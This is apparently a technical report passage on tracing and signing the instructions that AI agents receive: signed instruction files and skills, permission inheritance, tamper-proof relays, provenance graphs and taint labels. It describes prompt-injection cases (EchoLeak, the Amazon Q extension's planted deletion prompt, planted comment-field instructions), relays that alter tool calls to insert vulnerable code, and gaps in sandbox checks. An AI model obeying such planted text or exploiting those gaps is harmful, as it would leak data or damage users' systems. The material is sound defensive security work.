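| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the other components, with times and identifiers |
| The system | Exact model and system version, settings such as temperature, public documentation | Training and system documentation, changes to the harness and model |
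| Tools | Name, version, available actions and access requirements | Calls, results and errors, how the agent got access, what instructions it had and how they reached it |

Investigators may need more than a record of model calls, such as the state of a tool before and after the agent used it (the contents of a shopping cart, for example). An agent's browser log may also not show that the user accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. To reconstruct an incident, investigators need the same model version and runtime environment, and in serious cases access to the harness code or the model's internals. Ezell and colleagues suggest providing this access under supervision on the developer's premises.

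Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user, and Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after they reported it. The public advisories identify the email as the entry point, but do not show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a trusted request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To investigate this, Ezell and colleagues ask for the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning, and the documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix. They acknowledge that even the reasoning might not settle the question, because a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it produced its output.

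Their proposal's lists of what to keep include no hash chain or outside witness, so an investigator would have to trust the company that supplied the logs. The lists also depend on companies cooperating voluntarily where no law applies. Public incident databases draw on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include prompts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a July 2026 review, still describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

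Full logs may contain trade secrets and other people's data, so Ezell and colleagues expect companies to share them only with certain parties, such as regulators, who may lack the expertise to analyse them. Birkholz and colleagues add that whoever holds the records should log, for each disclosure, who read what, when and on what legal basis. To keep the public informed, Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the incident data or reporting regularly on trends. A report on trends would not help Harlow, which needs the records of the Tuesday call and the March call that produced the note.

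## Signing instruction files before an agent loads them

Evidence of origin can exist before the agent starts if someone wrote the text in advance, as with the supplier's project file. If an employee signs the file when approving it, an auditor can later check the signature without relying on the supplier's log.

A signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file, software hashes it and uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature fits the file. If someone changes a character, the check fails, and they can't make a new signature that fits without the private key. But they could sign the altered file with their own key and supply the matching public key, so the auditor has to get the signer's public key from a source that person doesn't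 control.

### One file through nono

nolabs-ai's *nono* is an open-source program that runs agents such as Claude Code and Codex in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses they can reach. It can also check the signatures on instruction files before it starts the agent. Its developers are the team behind Sigstore, a widely used set of tools for signing software.

Suppose the supplier keeps its rule about old register entries in `AGENTS.md`, and an employee signs revision 58. nono then does the following:

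1. It hashes the file with SHA-256.
2. It writes a statement in the in-toto format, a standard for claims about software, with the file's name, its hash and a label for the signing key.
3. It puts the statement in an envelope and signs it together with a label for its format, so that nobody can pass off the same bytes as another kind of document.
4. It adds a fingerprint of the public key and saves the result, called a Sigstore bundle, next to the file as `AGENTS.md.bundle`.

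The statement for this file would contain roughly this:

```
type      instruction file
subject   AGENTS.md, sha256 71fa...
signer    keyed, "nono-keystore:default"
```

The bundle contains the hash but not the rule, so an auditor also needs a copy of the file.

When someone starts the agent through nono, nono searches the working folder for files that match patterns in a trust policy. For each file, it recalculates the hash, compares the name and hash with those in the bundle, and verifies the signature with the publisher's public key. It also checks that the policy lists the publisher and that the file is not on a blocklist. In the strictest mode, the agent does not start if any file is unsigned or fails a check. The other modes let the agent start anyway.

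Files that pass the signature check become read-only for the run. If MJ Rathbun's operator had signed `SOUL.md` and used such a check, the agent could not have edited the file during the run. The signature would have shown which version the operator approved, but not who wrote each line.

The check is weaker on macOS than on Linux, where nono also verifies a file when the agent first opens it. On macOS, version 0.47 checks only the files that exist at the start, so an agent could write a new instruction file during the run and then read it unchecked. In strict mode, the macOS version refuses to start the agent if the policy names a specific file that is missing.

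### Signing without a long-lived key

Anyone who steals the employee's private key can sign files in the employee's name. In nono, a bundle made with a stored key has no outside timestamp, so an auditor could not tell from the bundles alone which signatures came before the theft.

Keyless signing, which nono also accepts, leaves no key to steal. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes the steps for a build on GitHub:

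1. The build job gets a token from GitHub that identifies its repository and its workflow, the script that defines the job.
2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity for a few minutes.
3. The job signs the file.
4. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature and certificate, and the job discards the private key.

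By the time a user checks the file, the certificate has expired. The log entry proves that the job signed the file while the certificate was still valid.

Two of the largest software registries already use this method for packages. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), npm adopted Sigstore-based attestations in 2023 and PyPI did so in 2024. These attestations identify who built a package, but not which registry distributed it.

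A keyless signature identifies a build job, not a person. To find out who approved the supplier's file, an auditor would need the commit, which is the entry in the repository's history that the job built the file from. Red Hat includes the commit in what the job signs, so the auditor could look up who reviewed it.

In nono, a trust policy lists the publishers to trust, and the policy file must also be signed. However, version 0.47 accepts a keyless signature on a policy from any identity, on the grounds that the user accepts the first policy by choice. If the user and the project both have policies, nono combines their lists of publishers, so a downloaded project might be able to add its own author to the user's trusted publishers.

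### One signature for a whole skill

A skill is a folder containing a main instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and often the scripts and reference texts that those instructions refer to. If the publisher signs only `SKILL.md`, an attacker can replace a script without invalidating the signature. Signing each file separately would detect the replacement, but the attacker could still delete a file along with its signature or combine files from different releases.

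A single fingerprint for the folder prevents this. In the method of Gen Digital, a security company, software hashes each file, writes one line per file or folder with its type, path and hash, and sorts the lines by path. For a small skill, the list might be:

```
file   SKILL.md                  5c19...
dir    scripts                   e3b0...
file   scripts/find_contact.py   a47e...
```

The fingerprint is computed from this list, so adding, deleting, renaming or editing any file changes the fingerprint. The list leaves out the signature file because a signature cannot cover the file that contains it.

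NVIDIA signs its skills in OpenSSF Model Signing, a format that extends Sigstore bundles to whole folders. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature is detached, or stored in its own file, `skill.oms.sig`, at the top of the skill's folder. It covers everything else in the folder. The user runs a verification program with the folder, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate. Verification should fail if anyone has added a file since signing, unless the user chooses to ignore unsigned files.

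nono can also sign up to 1,000 files together, but its check goes through the files listed in the bundle. If someone added a script that was not on the list and matched no pattern in the trust policy, version 0.47 would not notice it at the start.

NVIDIA signs a skill at the end of its review. *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes the review, which starts with a security scan, followed by a search for duplicates and a trial in which agents do a set of tasks with and without the skill. The owner then completes a description of the skill and its risks. The signature shows that the released folder is the one NVIDIA signed, but it can cover files that the security scan skipped, including the evaluation files.

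Counts of signed skills are harder to find than counts of published ones. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports collecting 98,380 skills from two community catalogues in January 2026. At that time, no agent vendor had an official registry of all skills in use, and the catalogues omitted private skills and those companies distribute internally. Without a full list, nobody can calculate what share of skills are signed.

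### Signed agent cards

An agent may use a document called an agent card to tell other agents what it can do. The supplier's sorting agent might read the accounts agent's card before giving that agent the Harlow task. An attacker who replaced the card could insert false tool descriptions or redirect the sorting agent's messages.

Red Hat's developers added keyless signatures for these cards to Rossoctl, open-source software that manages agents on a cluster of servers. When Rossoctl reads a signed card, it verifies the signature and the log entry and checks that the card came from the expected repository and workflow. A separate check at run time confirms that the card belongs to the program presenting it, since an impostor could present a genuine card. The signature check is still needed because a genuine program could present an altered card.

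A team can first run the signature check in audit mode, which reports failures without blocking anything. Once the team turns on enforcement, cards with invalid signatures never become active, but unsigned cards still do, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An attacker who can replace a signed card could therefore get past the signature check by substituting an unsigned one. The card's status would show that it had no signature, but someone would have to look at the status to notice. The run-time check might also catch the substitution.

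Red Hat acknowledges that neither check proves an agent has the skills its card claims. The signing code is still in development and is not part of a supported product.

### Tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol does not yet support signed tool descriptions. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, a tool definition can have a name, a title, a description, icons, input and output formats, and annotations about the tool's behaviour. It has no signature field, and none of the changes in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds one. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the client decides which servers to trust.

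The protocol's Security Interest Group is working on related problems. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, first adopted in June 2026, listed a draft proposal for checking a server's identity before an agent uses it. It left open how to protect server packages and what should happen when a tool changes after approval. A later version of the group's page still includes signed assertions and changes after approval in the group's scope.

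Outside proposals go further. *CTMS* specifies how to sign tool descriptions with Sigstore and requires the client to verify a description before passing it to the model. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing both tool definitions and individual messages. That draft, submitted to the IETF, was set to expire on 14 September 2026.

Signed descriptions would reveal edits by anyone without the signing key, such as the company running a relay. But a server's owner could still sign a harmful description. To catch that, the client would have to store a hash of the description the user approved and ask for approval again if the description changed. Clients can already do this without changing the protocol. Operators should also keep the text itself because, as *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) points out, the protocol's registry does not version tool definitions.

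Publishers can sign the packages for servers that run on the user's own machine. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the publisher signs each release and the client checks the signature with a public key it already has. The signature covers the tool's description if that description is fixed text in the package, but it also covers any hidden routine or compromised component in the same release.

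The Model Context Protocol also has an extension that lets a server supply skills. According to the protocol's site, the extension became final on 13 September 2026. Arcade, which sells connections between agents and tools, described a late draft in which the server gives a SHA-256 hash for each file. At least one client, fast-agent, refuses any file that does not match its hash. This check catches damage and later changes to a stored copy, but an intruder who controls the server can replace both the file and its hash. When a server generates a skill on request, for example to suit a particular customer, the draft lets it mark the files as dynamic instead of giving hashes.

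### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on the supplier's `AGENTS.md` shows that someone with the private key signed those exact bytes. The rule in the file could still be bad. *After the Party* (2026), a study of a registry of OpenClaw skills, notes that signed provenance and integrity checks each certify "something narrow", but not safety or observed behaviour. NVIDIA likewise warns that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

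The file could also be out of date. If the employee signed revisions 57 and 58, both signatures remain valid, so revision 57 will still pass the check on a computer that hasn't updated. The package arrangement in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* deals with this by recording the current release in separate metadata. In nono, the supplier could add the old revision to the blocklist.

A signature also doesn't show that the harness loaded the file. If the folder also has an unsigned `AGENTS.override.md` and the trust policy covers only `AGENTS.md`, the signed file passes the check, but Codex sends the model the override. The policy therefore has to cover every file name that the harness might load. Codex's size limit can also cut a signed file short, so an investigator still needs the recorded request to confirm which instructions the model received.

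Even if the request contains the whole file, the model may not follow the file's instructions. The signature would still be valid if the agent had ignored the rule about old register entries.

Signed instructions can also lead an agent to load unsigned text. Suppose the supplier installs a signed skill for finding customers' contacts, and its `SKILL.md` tells the agent to look up each dental practice in a business directory. The agent opens the old page, and the bookkeeper's address enters the next request as a tool result. Every file in the skill still matches the signature. An investigator can trace the decision to consult a directory to the skill's publisher, but the signature doesn't show who wrote the directory entry. If a stranger had planted an instruction on the page, it would have entered the request the same way.

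### The Amazon Q Developer extension

In July 2025, hostile text entered an official release of Amazon's Visual Studio Code extension for its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the build configuration had overly broad permissions. An attacker used the token to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

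AWS does not say what the code was for. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, it was meant to call the assistant's command-line version when the extension started. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the attacker inserted commands intended to delete users' files and cloud resources.

A signature added by the release process would not have stopped this. Amazon's own process built the release from Amazon's repository, so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid, and a keyless certificate would have correctly named the repository and workflow.

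Signing could have helped with the investigation. With a signed record of the commit, investigators could have traced the installed extension back to the malicious change, and users could have distinguished the official 1.84.0 from a copy that someone altered later. AWS did publish a SHA-256 hash for version 1.84.0, which users can compare with the hash of their own copy.

Signing might have prevented the release if a reviewer had been required to sign each change with a key that the token gave no access to, and the release process had rejected unsigned changes. The reviewer would still have had to notice the malicious code. A check like nono's on `AGENTS.md` and similar files would probably have missed the prompt, because it was in the extension's program code.

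AWS revoked the token, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0. It found that a syntax error had prevented the code from running successfully, although the code remained in existing installations of 1.84.0. An investigator who found that version on a developer's computer could trace the prompt to its source, but the prompt had probably never reached a model.

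## Signing instructions created during a run

An employee can sign a project file before a run starts, but nobody can approve in advance a task that one agent will write for another during the run. Software has to sign such an instruction when the model writes it, and something has to check the signature before the receiving agent acts on it. Ordinary code applies the same check every time, while a model doing the checking might be misled by planted text.

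### Secret words, permissions and tags

In *Signed-Prompt*, Suo (2024) used one model to sign instructions and another to check them. The first, an encoder, replaced any wording of "delete" in the authorised user's instructions with an invented word, "toeowx". The second turned "toeowx" into a command that an outside program would run, and the ordinary word "delete" into an invalid command. A planted instruction to delete every email would use the ordinary word, so the program would delete nothing.

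No attack succeeded in Suo's small tests, where the attackers did not have the secret word, but one of the two models acted on only 73% of the user's own signed commands in a multilingual set. The secret word, "toeowx", works in any sentence, whereas a real signature is valid for only one text. The word is therefore a password, and it appears in plain text in the model input. A trace, a saved note or a compaction summary could contain it, and anyone who read it there could use it.

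*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) checks permissions in code. The user's device attaches the current permissions to each prompt, and the server compares every action the model proposes with those permissions before running it. In one example, a recipe website contains a planted instruction to email the user's password to a stranger. The server lets the model read the site but blocks the email. Chan acknowledges that the server would still run a harmful action if the permissions allowed it.

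*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that combines checks in code with defences that depend on the model. It wraps each user message and tool result in tags that give its source and a short hash, such as `7c3d0c6d`. Code calculates the hash from the text, its origin and other details, and can reject the text before the model reads it if the hash does not match. Code also enforces a certificate that lists what the agent may do. The other defences depend on the model, which is told to distrust whatever is inside the tags.

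In one of their examples, the agent fetches a week's emails, and one email tells it to forward messages to an attacker. The tool result's hash would be correct, because nobody changed the emails after the framework tagged them. The model itself notices the planted instruction and leaves it out of its report. Neelou and colleagues give no measurements of how often a model would do this, and they warn that some models may misinterpret the defensive instructions. The old directory page in the Harlow case would also have had a correct hash, and it contained no suspicious instruction for the model to notice.

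### Permissions that pass from parent to child

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose signing every instruction in a run, including those that models write, and attaching permissions that code enforces. Each instruction becomes a record with these fields:

- the text;
- an identifier;
- a link to the parent, the instruction it was derived from, with the parent's identifier, text and signature;
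- a link to the root, the instruction that started the run, with the same three items;
- a policy, which sets out what the agent may do under this instruction;
- metadata.

If K is the agent's private key and H is a hash function, the signature is

signature = Sign(H(text, id, parent, policy, metadata), K)

The software adds the root link before it signs, so the signature also covers the link. The harness, not the model, has to hold the key and compute the signature.

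Suppose an employee of the dental supplier asks an agent for a report on fourth-quarter sales. The agent derives an instruction to search for the orders, and from that an instruction to read a table. The record of the last instruction contains the search instruction as its parent and the employee's request as its root, so an investigator could use that record alone to trace a database call back to the employee's words. Tracing a longer chain would also require the log, because the record of a fourth instruction would contain the third and the first but not the second. Storing only the parent and the root keeps the lineage information in each record from growing with the length of the chain.

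A policy has a set of allowed resources, a set of denied resources and limits such as a maximum number of rows. A derived instruction, or child, gets its policy from three others:

allowed(child) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

denied(child) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organisation)

limits(child) = the strictest of the three

The symbol ∩ means the items in all of the sets, and ∪ means the items in any of them, so the child may use a resource only if all three policies allow it and none denies it.

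The sales report might have these policies, with the two derived instructions in bold:

| Policy | Allowed tables | Denied tables | Most rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | orders, customers, stock | passwords | 1,000 |
| Organisation | orders, customers, stock | payroll | 800 |
| Search tool | orders, customers, payroll | none | 500 |
| **Search for the orders** | orders, customers | passwords, payroll | 500 |
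| Table reader | orders, stock, passwords | none | 200 |
| **Read a table** | orders | passwords, payroll | 200 |

For the search instruction, the allowed set is

{orders, customers, stock} ∩ {orders, customers, payroll} ∩ {orders, customers, stock} = {orders, customers}

For the instruction after it, the search instruction is the parent and the table reader is the tool:

{orders, customers} ∩ {orders, stock, passwords} ∩ {orders, customers, stock} = {orders}

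Suppose a stranger writes in an order's comment field that whoever reads it should check the passwords table before finishing. The search returns this comment, and the model writes the instruction "Read the passwords table". The table reader allows access to that table, but the call fails because the table is missing from the instruction's allowed set and is also in its denied set.

The rule guarantees that permissions never grow from parent to child. Take any action that the child's policy permits, on some resource *r*:

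1. *r* is in the child's allowed set. That set contains only resources that are also in the parent's allowed set, so the parent allows *r*.
2. *r* is not in the child's denied set. That set contains everything the parent denies, so the parent does not deny *r*.
3. The action meets the child's limits. These are at least as strict as the parent's, so it meets the parent's limits too.

The parent's policy therefore permits the action. The same argument applies at every step back to the root, so no derived instruction can permit anything that the employee's request did not. The proof does not depend on what the model wrote or why.

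When the employee told an agent not to write to any of 30 customers, the request's policy could have denied email to those customers. The second sub-agent then could not have written to Harlow, even though its prompt no longer mentioned the ban.

Someone still has to turn the employee's sentence into a policy. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that some schemes may rely on a model to select the permissions, and that the cryptography only prevents later delegation from expanding them. If that model left out the ban on emailing customers, every later agent could hold a correctly signed permission to email them.

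The rule can also block useful work. The employee, the organisation and the table reader all allow the stock table, but the search tool does not, so the last instruction cannot use that table. If the report needed stock figures, the software would have to derive a new instruction directly from the employee's request. The companion paper *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) rules out overrides because an exception would invalidate the proof. An administrator who needs an exception has to create a temporary group with time-limited permissions.

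### The check at the tool

Code at each tool enforces the policies. It looks up the caller's public key, verifies the signature on the call and fetches the tool's and the organisation's policies from stores that the agent does not control. It then combines these with the policy in the call. It blocks the call if any check fails or if the combined policy denies or does not allow it.

The proof assumes that whoever derived the instruction followed the rule. In the published steps, the code takes the derived instruction's policy from the signed call, and no step compares it with the parent's policy. An intruder who controlled the software that holds the agent's key might therefore be able to sign a more permissive policy than the parent's. One worked example checks the parent's signature, which would help if the code also recalculated the derived instruction's policy. Without that recalculation,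 the tool's and the organisation's policies would still apply, but the employee's restrictions might not.

### When a misled agent signs

In the sales example, the software signs the instruction to read the passwords table as it would any other instruction. The signature correctly shows which agent wrote the instruction, but not whether a stranger influenced it. In a similar case in the companion paper, a policy blocks an attempt to read a credentials file "despite valid signature from the authenticated LLM". In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) likewise say of their own signing scheme that if the software signs an output that an attacker directed, the record is accurate, and preventing the output requires a separate control.

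The parent link would not lead an investigator to the stranger's line either, because it points to the search instruction and the line arrived in the search result. Rajagopalan and Rao protect results separately, in a hash chain of the agent's history. But the stranger's line would be a valid part of that chain, because it came from an authorised call to a genuine tool.

Only the permission rule limits the harm, and it blocks only what the policies forbid. In the Harlow case, the agent had permission to read account files and to send email, so every signature and policy check would have passed. If the supplier had added a limit, enforced in code, that allowed customer files to go only to the contact in the register, it would have blocked the email to the bookkeeper. But the same limit would also stop the agent from sending files to any newer contact it found by following the project file's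 rule.

The proof also covers only one action at a time. An agent with permission to read the customer table and send email can email the table to a stranger. The companion paper partly addresses this with policies that permit an action only after a signed record shows that another has finished. For example, a policy can allow an export only after anonymisation. However, someone has to foresee the dangerous combination and write the policy. Rajagopalan and Rao call policy writing the biggest limitation of their approach, and acknowledge that the approach does not "verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions".

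They do include a check on intent, but it is optional and advisory. A model compares the root instruction with the current operation and scores the drift from 0 to 1. This could catch the jump from a sales report to a passwords table. It would probably not catch the Harlow email, because sending Harlow's file to someone who appears to be its contact closely matches the task, even if the address is old.

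### The reported 100% detection

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They sort attacks into six categories, which they call exhaustive, and show one representative attack for each:

| Category | Main defence they list |
|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Signature check |
| Disguised file names | Code at the tool puts the name back together |
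| Rephrased requests that drift from the task | Drift check |
| False entries in the history | Hash chain |
| Harmless steps that lead to a forbidden file | Permission rule |
| Reuse of an old instruction | Sequence numbers |

The defence for rephrased requests is the advisory drift check, so that part of the result depends on a model's judgement rather than on the proof. The paper does not give the number of attacks in each category, and a footnote defers the full evaluation details until acceptance. Without those details, readers cannot tell how varied the attacks were or whether any used only permitted actions.

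The more detailed companion paper reports the same perfect score on 174 test cases, but these come from 11 attack patterns with 18 variants, repeated across frameworks and configurations. Repeating an attack in another framework is a reasonable test of whether the software works there, but it adds little evidence about how the system handles new attacks. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, the company behind the platform the system extends, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

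The cryptographic part of the result is easier to accept, because an attacker cannot forge another agent's signature by rewording a prompt if the keys are safe and the code at the tools is correct.

### Tasks that cross between companies

Signatures are more useful when two companies disagree about who assigned a task. Suppose an outside firm runs the sorting agent that gave the supplier's agent the Harlow task. If only the supplier signs the record, the supplier could name the firm's agent as the parent without the firm's consent. An intruder who stole the supplier's key could do the same.

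*HDP* (2026) describes a token that records which person authorised the work and within what scope. Each agent that passes the work on adds a signed entry, and a recipient can check the whole chain with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier. Liu and Yu note that this design does not account for stolen keys.

The paper compares three ways to record the link between a parent agent and a child agent run by different companies. In two of them, only the child's company signs, so anyone with that company's key can claim a false parent. In the third, both companies sign a description of the link, so the supplier could not attribute the task to the sorting firm without that firm's signature.

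Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks on a local system in which one agent found another, delegated to it and used its output. All 30 records passed verification, and a false claim signed only with the child's key failed. The average task took 813 milliseconds with the signed evidence and 771 without it. Their design still depends on both companies protecting their keys and on a registry admitting only genuine companies. If an intruder had both keys, all three designs would fail.

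### Responses that change between model and agent

Rajagopalan and Rao assume that the model's output reaches the agent's software unmodified. A relay between the model and the software could alter a tool call, which the software would then sign as the agent's own.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this weakness. Many agents let users enter the address of a relay, which users often do to save money or to reach a model that is unavailable in their region. Of the 25 widely used agents and similar programs in the study, 23 accepted the user's own key or a custom address. The connections on both sides of the relay are encrypted, but the relay decrypts each message to forward it, so it can change a tool call in the response without the harness detecting the change.

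Luo and colleagues built a relay that altered model responses to plant security weaknesses in code, and tested it with five models. On bug fixes for Django, a web framework, the code failed a hidden security check in 69% of runs, compared with 10.5% when the relay forwarded responses unchanged. About half of the altered fixes still passed the public tests. On a set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted weakness.

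Changing a tool call after the model produces it could seriously mislead an investigation. The harness would log the altered call as the model's output, and the investigator might search the prompts, notes and tool results for text that caused it, when no such text exists. The provider's record would show the original call, if the investigator could get that record.

Some relays tamper with responses. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) studied 28 paid and 400 free relays in *Your Agent Is Mine*. One paid relay and eight free ones injected malicious code into tool calls, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

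*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later tested 20 relays and found no confirmed injection in 3,332 responses. The test used harmless, separate requests, so it could have missed a relay that tampers only in long conversations or when it sees login details. The sample of relays was also not random. Four relays returned tool calls although the request had disabled them, but none did so in a second round 11 to 18 days later.

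Five relays in that study reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could not determine whether the relays had added text or only counted tokens differently. If the relays had added text, the model would have read thousands of tokens that were missing from the operator's log.

### Signing the fields that trigger actions

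Luo and colleagues propose a defence called sign-c. It puts a signing program on the provider's side, in front of the model, and a checking program next to the agent. The relay stays between them but has no signing key.

Signing the whole response would cause false alarms, because honest relays often reorder fields or change spacing. The provider's program therefore reduces each response to a standard form containing only what determines the agent's actions: the tool calls in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. Replacing an email address in a tool call changes this form, but rearranging the same fields does not.

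Each exchange then takes these steps:

1. The program next to the agent signs the outgoing request, and the provider's program checks that signature.
2. The model produces its response.
3. The provider's program signs a session number, a turn number, a hash of the request and a hash of the response, with both in standard form.
4. The relay forwards the response and the signature.
5. The program next to the agent recalculates the hashes from what it sent and received. It lets the agent act only if they match and the signature is valid.

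The session and turn numbers prevent the relay from reusing an old response. The relay might also remove the signature, so the local program keeps a list of routes whose responses must be signed and rejects any unsigned response from them. The public key and this list must reach the user through a channel the relay does not control, such as a direct connection to the provider or a signed installation package. The relay can still refuse to forward messages, but the user would notice.

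In tests on new-api, a popular open-source relay, sign-c rejected every altered response and did not wrongly reject any of 694 honest ones. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, and the model's median response time was 17,796 milliseconds:

2.97 / 17,796 = 0.000167, or 0.0167%

The percentage is low partly because the responses were slow, but the same work would add only about 0.3% to a one-second response.

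The tests with honest responses covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not relays that reassemble a streamed response or convert one provider's format to another's, although such conversion is common. *AEX* (2026) proposes another signing scheme, meant to detect inserted, missing or reordered pieces of a stream.

The signature in sign-c also does not cover prose, so a relay could change the agent's explanation of its action without invalidating the signature. Prompts are prose too, so their wording may be unprotected unless the operator turns on sign-c's optional encryption, which covers the message body and leaves only the details needed for forwarding readable.

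An operator cannot deploy this defence alone. Luo and colleagues ran the signing program themselves, but in normal use the provider would have to run it and publish a key. They suggest that providers put the signature in a response header, which existing software could ignore. One provider could start without waiting for the others. Wu and colleagues point out that the protection would also depend on which fields the provider signs and which signers the client trusts.

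*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to protect the path without the provider's help. The part of the relay that handles messages runs in a hardware enclave, an isolated area of the processor that the relay's operator cannot read or change. Before sending anything readable, the user's software checks a signed statement of which code is running there. This added about six milliseconds per request. The relay's operator has to adopt the method, and users need to know that the code is safe, because the statement only identifies it.

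Until a provider or relay offers such protection, an operator can connect directly to the provider or have the harness refuse any tool call outside the agent's permissions. The permission check would have stopped the disabled tool calls that Wu and colleagues received, but it would not stop a relay from changing the address in an email the agent is allowed to send.

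## Tracing text from its source to an action

If no relay changed the tool call that sent Harlow's file to the bookkeeper, the investigator has to trace the call back to the texts that led to it, some of which came from other runs. A provenance graph links the records of those runs. Its nodes represent texts and steps, and its edges represent the relations between them.

### The Harlow run as a graph

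Logs often put a tool call and its result on one line. Wang and colleagues explain that a graph separates the two, because running a tool is a step and its result is a text. The table below shows the graph for the Harlow email, assuming that the March note came from an email. It leaves out texts unrelated to the address, such as the account file.

| Step | Texts it used | Text it generated |
|---|---|---|
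| Model call in March (run 871, call 12) | An email | The saved note |
| Sorting agent's model call (run 2209, call 3) | An incoming request | The task |
| Accounts agent's model call (run 2210, call 6) | Company prompt, project file, note, task | A tool call to open the directory page |
| Harness runs `open_page` | That tool call | The directory page |
| Accounts agent's model call (run 2210, call 7) | Company prompt, project file, note, task, directory page | A tool call to email the bookkeeper |
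| Harness runs `send_email` | That tool call | The sent email |

Every entry in the second column is a "used" edge, and every entry in the third is a "generated" edge. A short program can follow them backwards:

```
trace(text):
    step = the step that generated the text
    for each source the step used:
        report the source
        trace(source)
```

The program starts at the tool call that emailed the bookkeeper and traces back to call 7 and the five texts that call used. It then traces the note to the March email, the task to the incoming request, and the directory page to the tool call that opened it. It reaches all eight earlier texts in the graph.

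The query is useful because it finds the March email, which does not appear anywhere in Tuesday's requests. The investigator can also follow the edges forwards from that email to find other runs that loaded the note. But the query does not rule out any text in the graph, since every text there leads to the action.

Other types of edge could narrow it. Wang and colleagues define nine relations, which need different kinds of evidence:

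| Relation | Example from the Harlow case | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Used, generated, updated | Call 7 used the note | Mostly from the harness's log |
| Derived from | The note is a shortened version of the March email | Check whether one text is a transformation of the other |
| Triggered, depended on | The project file's rule led the agent to open the directory | Rerun the agent without the text, or a similar test |
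| Supports, contradicts, invalidates | News of the bookkeeper's departure invalidates the note | Compare what the texts say |

The terms "used", "generated" and "derived from" come unchanged from the W3C standard. "Supports" and "contradicts" have no counterpart there, because the standard covers how things were produced, not how their contents compare.

Each edge also has an origin, according to the survey. The harness may have logged it, a person or a model may have inferred it afterwards, or the agent may have declared it, for example by citing a source. An investigator who combines all three kinds in one graph without labeling them could easily mistake a guess for a logged fact.

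### Recording the graph with PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C standard with node types for AI agents, tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses. Its software builds the graph while the agent works. The developer adds a line of code to each tool so that the software records the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around model calls saves the prompt, the response and the model's settings. The software then links each tool run to the model calls that informed it.

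One demonstration of a provenance graph used a workflow modelled on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the results of several settings for the next one, and an AI agent chooses between them. The agent also considers its earlier decisions, so one mistake could spread through the rest of the print. With the graph, an engineer can retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising decision, or trace faulty data back to its origin and forward to the layers it affected.

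The evaluation was preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still in development, and Souza and colleagues give no figures for the graph's completeness or accuracy.

The supplier would have to adapt PROV-AGENT for the Harlow case by adding a node for each segment of text. PROV-AGENT has one prompt node per model call, so a query would otherwise stop at a single block containing the company's prompt, the note and everything else. One of the example queries is also worded as if it could show how a decision influenced later activities, which the graph can't establish. The query follows "used" and "generated" edges, so it returns every later step that had the decision among its inputs, including any that would have gone the same way without it.

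### Why taint labels spread

A taint label marks data as coming from an untrusted source and follows it through a system. In ordinary software, the label can travel with a value whenever the program copies the value. A language model's output comes with no such label. The model may copy an address from a page, paraphrase the page, or make a different decision because of it, and nothing outside the model shows which of these happened.

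The cautious solution is to assume that a model's output depends on everything in its input. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. In the simplest version, each text is labeled either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The symbol ⊔ combines labels, and the result is U if any of them is U.

If the supplier trusts its prompt, its project file, its own notes and the sorting agent, the label for call 6 is

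T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T = T

The agent then opens the directory page, which is untrusted, and the label for call 7 becomes

T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U

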